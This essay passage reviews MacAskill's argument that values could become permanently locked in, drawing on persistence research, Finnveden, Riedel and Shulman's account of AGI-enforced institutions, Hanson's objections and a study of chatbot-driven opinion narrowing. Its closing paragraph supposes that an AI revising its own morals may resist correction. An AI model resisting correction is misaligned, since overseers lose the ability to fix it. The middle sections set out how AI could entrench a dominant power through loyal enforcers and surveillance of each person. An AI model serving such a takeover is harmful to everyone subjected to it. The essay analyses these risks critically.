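The economist Hans-Joachim Voth, co-author of two of the 30 studies, defended the field before that retest appeared. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), he agrees that many papers are weak. He criticizes one that predicts today's incomes from technology in 1000 BC, even though that technology poorly predicts incomes in between. His better evidence comes from people who moved. Africans living away from their ancestral region still trust less if that region was heavily raided, which is hard to explain by where they live now. He also cites German data in which parents' attitudes to risk and trust explain 7 to 11 percent of the variation in their grown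 children's attitudes.

If attitudes passed only from parents to children, a link that weak would almost vanish after a few generations. Voth suggests that some attitudes lie dormant instead. Austrian towns that Ottoman armies ravaged in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. They swung to the far right only after 2005, when the Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union.

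The dispute was still open in 2025, when Conley and Kelly published their paper in the Journal of International Economics. Zanella (2025) replicated *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* and reproduced the mistrust results exactly in the survey round that Nunn and Wantchekon had used, but some of the central results failed in later rounds. This problem is separate from the geographical one and may be more serious for a claim about lasting mistrust. In *Colonial Persistence*, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) find measurable effects of colonial rule today but note that many colonial interventions left none. Given these mixed results, MacAskill's caution looks justified.

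Even if all these results were solid, they would be weak evidence about hardening, because most of them compare one past date with one present date and so can't show whether an influence grew firmer or faded in between. Sevilla calls that question open and expects fading, if only because everyone has so many ancestors. *On the persistence of persistence* uses a more suitable design, following African tax revenues from 1900 to 2015 as a measure of how capable states were. It finds that population density and the identity of the colonial power, two influences that earlier studies had stressed, did not have a persistent effect.

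The method also detects only differences between places, so it would miss a value that had spread everywhere, however hard that value had become to change. It could therefore overlook evidence for MacAskill's view.

### Survivors, and an old institution that fell

MacAskill picked cases that lasted, and such cases can look like hardening even when norms don't get harder to change with age. If 1,000 new norms each had an even chance of disappearing in any century, however old they were, about one would be left after ten centuries. A historian who studied only that one would find a crowded, turbulent beginning and then a thousand years of stability.

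A better test would follow all the norms from the start and check whether old ones disappear at a lower rate than young ones, but even that could mislead. Suppose half of the 1,000 norms are fragile and lose half their number each century, while the other half are sturdy and lose a tenth. In the first century, 30 percent of all the norms disappear. In the sixth, only 12 percent of those remaining do, because most of the fragile ones are already gone. Yet no single norm has become harder to remove. If norms harden, reformers have an advantage in attacking a bad one while it is young, but if some norms are just sturdier than others, a sturdy one is no easier to remove early than late. Even then, it still matters a great deal which norm gets established first.

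The history of slavery is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions harden with age. Slavery existed in the early agricultural civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China, so by 1800 it should have been among the hardest institutions on earth to remove. Taylor writes that until 1833 it was as much a part of British national life as the monarchy or the Church of England. Yet less than two centuries after Britain banned the slave trade, no country allowed slavery by law. Old attitudes can change even faster. Voth points out that views of homosexuality, corporal punishment and women's work have changed beyond recognition in about forty years.

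MacAskill has two possible answers. The first is that slavery lasted thousands of years before it fell, which makes it rigid by any ordinary standard. The second is that the institution Parliament abolished, plantation slavery in British colonies, was only about two centuries old. The first answer is fair, but it means that rigidity can end abruptly. The second makes it unclear why Confucianism, which scholars heavily reworked, should count as one institution 2,000 years old.

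Enforcement explains these cases better than age does. Armies hold the Korean border, and the Constitution's text is hard to change because three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. In China, examinations on the Confucian classics selected the officials who ran the state. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, the empire fell seven years later, and by the 1920s many educated Chinese were blaming Confucius for the country's weakness. Values enforced this way last as long as the enforcer survives and keeps the same aims, and few governments have done both for more than a few centuries.

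## How advanced AI could make values permanent

Every enforcer in history has depended on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes change sides. AGI is central to MacAskill's argument because it could enforce values in their place. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes this case in detail, and MacAskill relies on it heavily.

They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction meets this definition. So does a regime whose rulers could change its values but never will, which a definition based on what people are able to change would miss. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a tyrant's rash decree from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for centuries and is still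 willing to reconsider.

### What used to bring regimes down

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four things that have ended past regimes or changed their values.

| Source of change | Past example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders took the Soviet Union and communist China in new directions | AI systems need not die, and medicine might stop people ageing |
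| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions eventually run out, and a dominant power may be too far ahead for a new one to matter |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

The evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of rulers contribute to ideological change. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. An immortal dictator would still have to deal with generals, foreign armies and new inventions.

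### Copying a goal and carrying it out

A regime that wants its values to last must first record them. Writing is a poor way to do this because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of later technologies. A regime could instead store a complete digital mind and question it whenever a new problem came up. The mind might be a scanned human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the regime's founders.

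Copying errors are easy to control. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of damage, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.03 percent, and with five copies to about 0.001 percent. The copies have to be stored far apart, because a meteor could destroy every copy in one building. If they are, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all.

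Something must also keep acting on the stored goal. That requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in needs only an easier version, because human-level AI is enough and its goals need not match its makers' exactly. A dominant power could also use slow, expensive methods, because it could ban unaligned competitors. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, so failure wouldn't bring back ordinary politics.

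Value drift is a harder problem, because an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and learning could change its values if they are scattered across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. The proposed remedy is for the institution to load fresh copies of the original AI before a major decision, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their verdicts. MacAskill, in his 2025 essay for Forethought, likens this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Judges have changed the Constitution's effect without changing its text, which would be much harder if the interpreter could always be restored to its original state.

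If an argument repeatedly unsettled the copies, the institution could keep it away from them. The institution could even halt philosophy, or technological progress in general. An incoherent ideology might survive for a very long time if its enforcers stopped everyone from examining it.

The last part of the argument, on protection from disruption, assumes that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily. It could then assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. Less control might be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, build a rival power, or escape into space. Global natural disasters are rare, and most of them cause the worst damage by blocking sunlight, which machines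 running on nuclear power could survive.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are especially confident about millions of years, because a society that stayed on Earth and gave up growth and discovery would rarely encounter anything new. It would have to leave Earth to last a trillion years, and it might then meet aliens stronger than itself. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible. They call the arguments about storage and disruption solid but concede that they can't rule out every source of drift.

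These claims concern what AGI would make feasible, not what people will do with it. They also depend heavily on the assumption that one power already dominates the world. The three explain in detail how such a power could keep control, but say much less about how any power would gain it.

### From ten years to forever

MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting effects are fairly likely. He uses a roulette wheel to answer the objection that values will keep changing because they always have. The fact that a wheel is spinning is no evidence that it will spin forever. That is right, but we expect a wheel to stop because we know about friction, so the argument also requires a cause that would stop values from changing. MacAskill suggests several possible causes besides AGI-run institutions.

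The most interesting way advanced AI could make values permanent is by letting people design new beings. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the preferences of their children, and of the AI systems that will probably outnumber humans, each new generation would already agree with the last. A dictator's citizens would sincerely support the regime, so he would not need informers. People might also edit their own minds, so a zealot could make himself incapable of doubt. In space, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

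Leaders would need none of this at the start if they reached "lock-in escape velocity", using each term in power to secure a longer one. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and every term carries a 10 percent risk of losing power. About 35 percent of such regimes would survive ten terms, or 10,230 years, but all of them would fall eventually. If the risk also halved each term, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, about 81 percent would never fall. To have a chance of keeping power permanently, leaders would therefore have to keep getting better at holding it.

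Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals along with everything else. Rulers might therefore have to make society far more stable just to stay safe and in power for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had done that, making the stability last a few more centuries might take little extra effort.

MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have started a process that will make their values permanent. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in modified form. If the US builds superintelligence first, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked. The example illustrates path-dependence better than foresight, since nobody in 1787 could have planned for AGI. Thomas Jefferson might also have objected. In Forethought's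 *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill quotes him telling Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

### How likely, and how soon

In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill estimates a more than 80 percent chance that values will eventually be locked in, provided civilisation doesn't end first, and a more than 10 percent chance that this will happen this century. He does not assume that a single value system wins. In 2025, he estimated that the variance in the value of the future would fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

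Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. A one-in-three chance that something settles which it will be this century would cut the expected variance by a third. An event that is certain to happen but only shifts the odds of the good future, either up to 79 percent or down to 21 percent, would cut it by the same amount. The 2022 figures are chances that an event occurs, while the 2025 figure is how much uncertainty MacAskill expects this century's events to remove, so the change from "over 10 percent" to "a third" is not a tripling.

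MacAskill seems to have become more confident about AGI. A 2022 review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, infers from the book's notes that he then saw about a 33 percent chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2100. This figure is rough because it simply adds his 30 percent for explosive economic growth to his 3 percent for AI takeover. In 2025 he cited odds from the forecasting site Metaculus of 77 percent for AGI by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100.

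Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary partly because forecasters define it differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was mid-2030 for a system that passes a particular set of tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. On either definition, lock-in would come later, if at all, because somebody would still have to use AGI to bring it about.

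### Hanson's objections

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it and it still "rots".

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is a fairly good answer. Nations change partly because new people replace old ones, and software stops working partly because everything around it changes. An institution that can restart its original AI and keep its surroundings from changing would remove both causes. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would sit in a separate module, unaffected by whatever else it learns, but the institution's checks don't depend on such a module. Majority votes among copies of the AI correct random drift, but the copies may all go wrong together if they share a hidden flaw. No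 one has ever run an institution like this, so its reliability over even a century is a guess.

Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce a takeover either. He can easily imagine immortals who go on competing, and notes that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria, which do compete, were immortal. The only route to a takeover he finds in the book is "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI outgrows everyone else, and he is sceptical of it. MacAskill's strongest reply is that lock-in can happen without a takeover. Two rival countries could build AGI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, or each could become impossible to conquer. But he also expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because a small lead could quickly become decisive once AI speeds up its own development. That scenario is close to foom, so the disagreement about speed remains.

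Hanson's most useful objection is that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. A single power could take over and make its own values permanent, or competition could continue until the fittest values had spread everywhere. After a takeover, the final values depend on who won. But if competition always favours the same values, those values will spread everywhere regardless of who starts ahead, and early efforts to shape values will affect only how soon that happens.

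Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish these possibilities, and they suggest that AGI could largely stop competition from selecting values. If AI systems are equally good at gathering resources and winning wars whatever their goals, no goal has much of an advantage. This may be too simple, because a society that wants to enjoy its wealth now will still fall behind one that reinvests everything.

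Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he doubts that it will in future. The reply to this objection is the weakest. MacAskill calls good moral arguments a weak force, and the campaign against the slave trade needed political luck as well as pamphlets. Forethought has published his hope that AI advisers will help people to reflect better, but they would be a new tool, so this hope isn't evidence that reflection has changed values before.

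### Narrowing without a ruler

AI might also narrow people's views without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a chatbot learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the chatbot. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat what the users told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the chatbot then learns from their updated beliefs.

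In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. With N − 1 users and one chatbot, the outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's stated belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. If the product is above 1, confidence multiplies from round to round while real evidence only trickles in. New evidence soon counts for almost nothing, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

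Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and an "authority" whose views came only from theirs. One run was about whether history would judge that Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not leaving the Supreme Court. Opinions began in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the range of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it grew.

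The simulation is weak evidence about people, since copies of one model may agree more readily than people do. The mathematical model leaves out conversation between users and concerns a question with a right answer, which many disputes about values don't have. The real conversations are more informative, but users may also write differently after a release because the new version is good at different things. Even if the narrowing is real, the study tracks it over only a few releases, far too few to show that it would be permanent.

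### Fixing some things to keep others open

MacAskill's main advice in What We Owe The Future is to keep options open, through political experiments and eventually the long reflection, on which he would spend many centuries. One model for the experiments is Shenzhen, a Chinese special economic zone where income per person rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. He concedes in the notes that such zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries around them. But a few successes can still justify many failures if other places copy them.

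The long reflection needs time, and AI may not leave much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. They expect that by default there will be no time for long deliberation, so MacAskill's 2025 advice starts with asking governments to slow down AI's acceleration of research, postpone the settlement of space, and give new laws and institutions an expiry date. His model is Intelsat, an international satellite project that began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years later. Countries other than the US were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

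Expiry dates have a weakness that follows from MacAskill's own argument. If an institution that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure another twenty, it could eventually become permanent. Its leaders have to respect the expiry date only if somebody else is strong enough to enforce it.

The "lock-in paradox" is that keeping values open to change requires enforcing some fixed rules. Without them, the most aggressive ideology could win and then close off every alternative. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that, for now, we fix little more than a commitment to avoid extinction and other terrible outcomes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that allows change only through a few approved channels, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that building it might take some of the same methods as locking in a dogma.

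Hanson's warning about central powers is hard to dismiss, because a government strong enough to make the whole world stop and reflect could also end the reflection. In 2022 he complained that MacAskill hadn't considered this risk. MacAskill now does, and warns in Forethought's essay that a single project to build superintelligence makes autocracy more likely. The arrangements he favours include a coalition of democracies that balance one another and a leading country that spreads power among several companies. Dividing power this way makes a takeover less likely, but it also makes it harder to hold everyone to a long pause.

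Stein points out that openness isn't neutral, either. People who believe they already have the moral truth would object to it, because they lose something if the rules keep the question open for centuries. Ord observes that even reasonable moral views often imply that they should be locked in, in case a tempting rival takes over. Stein defends openness as a way to respect the autonomy of future people, but some of them may not value autonomy very highly.

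Developers face a similar choice when they decide what character to give an AI. MacAskill wants AI advisers that push back when a user's aims are selfish, because a president with principled advisers governs better than one surrounded by yes-men. Ideally, these AI advisers would be unsure what is good and try to find out, instead of following a fixed list of values. He argues that an AI that reasons about morality in a slightly wrong way may come to correct its mistakes, but one given slightly wrong values will tend to keep them. He doubts that companies will build such inquiring systems, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. These systems also carry a safety risk, because an AI that revises its own moral views may be less willing to let people correct it. But an AI that always accepts correction will serve whatever values its controllers already have.
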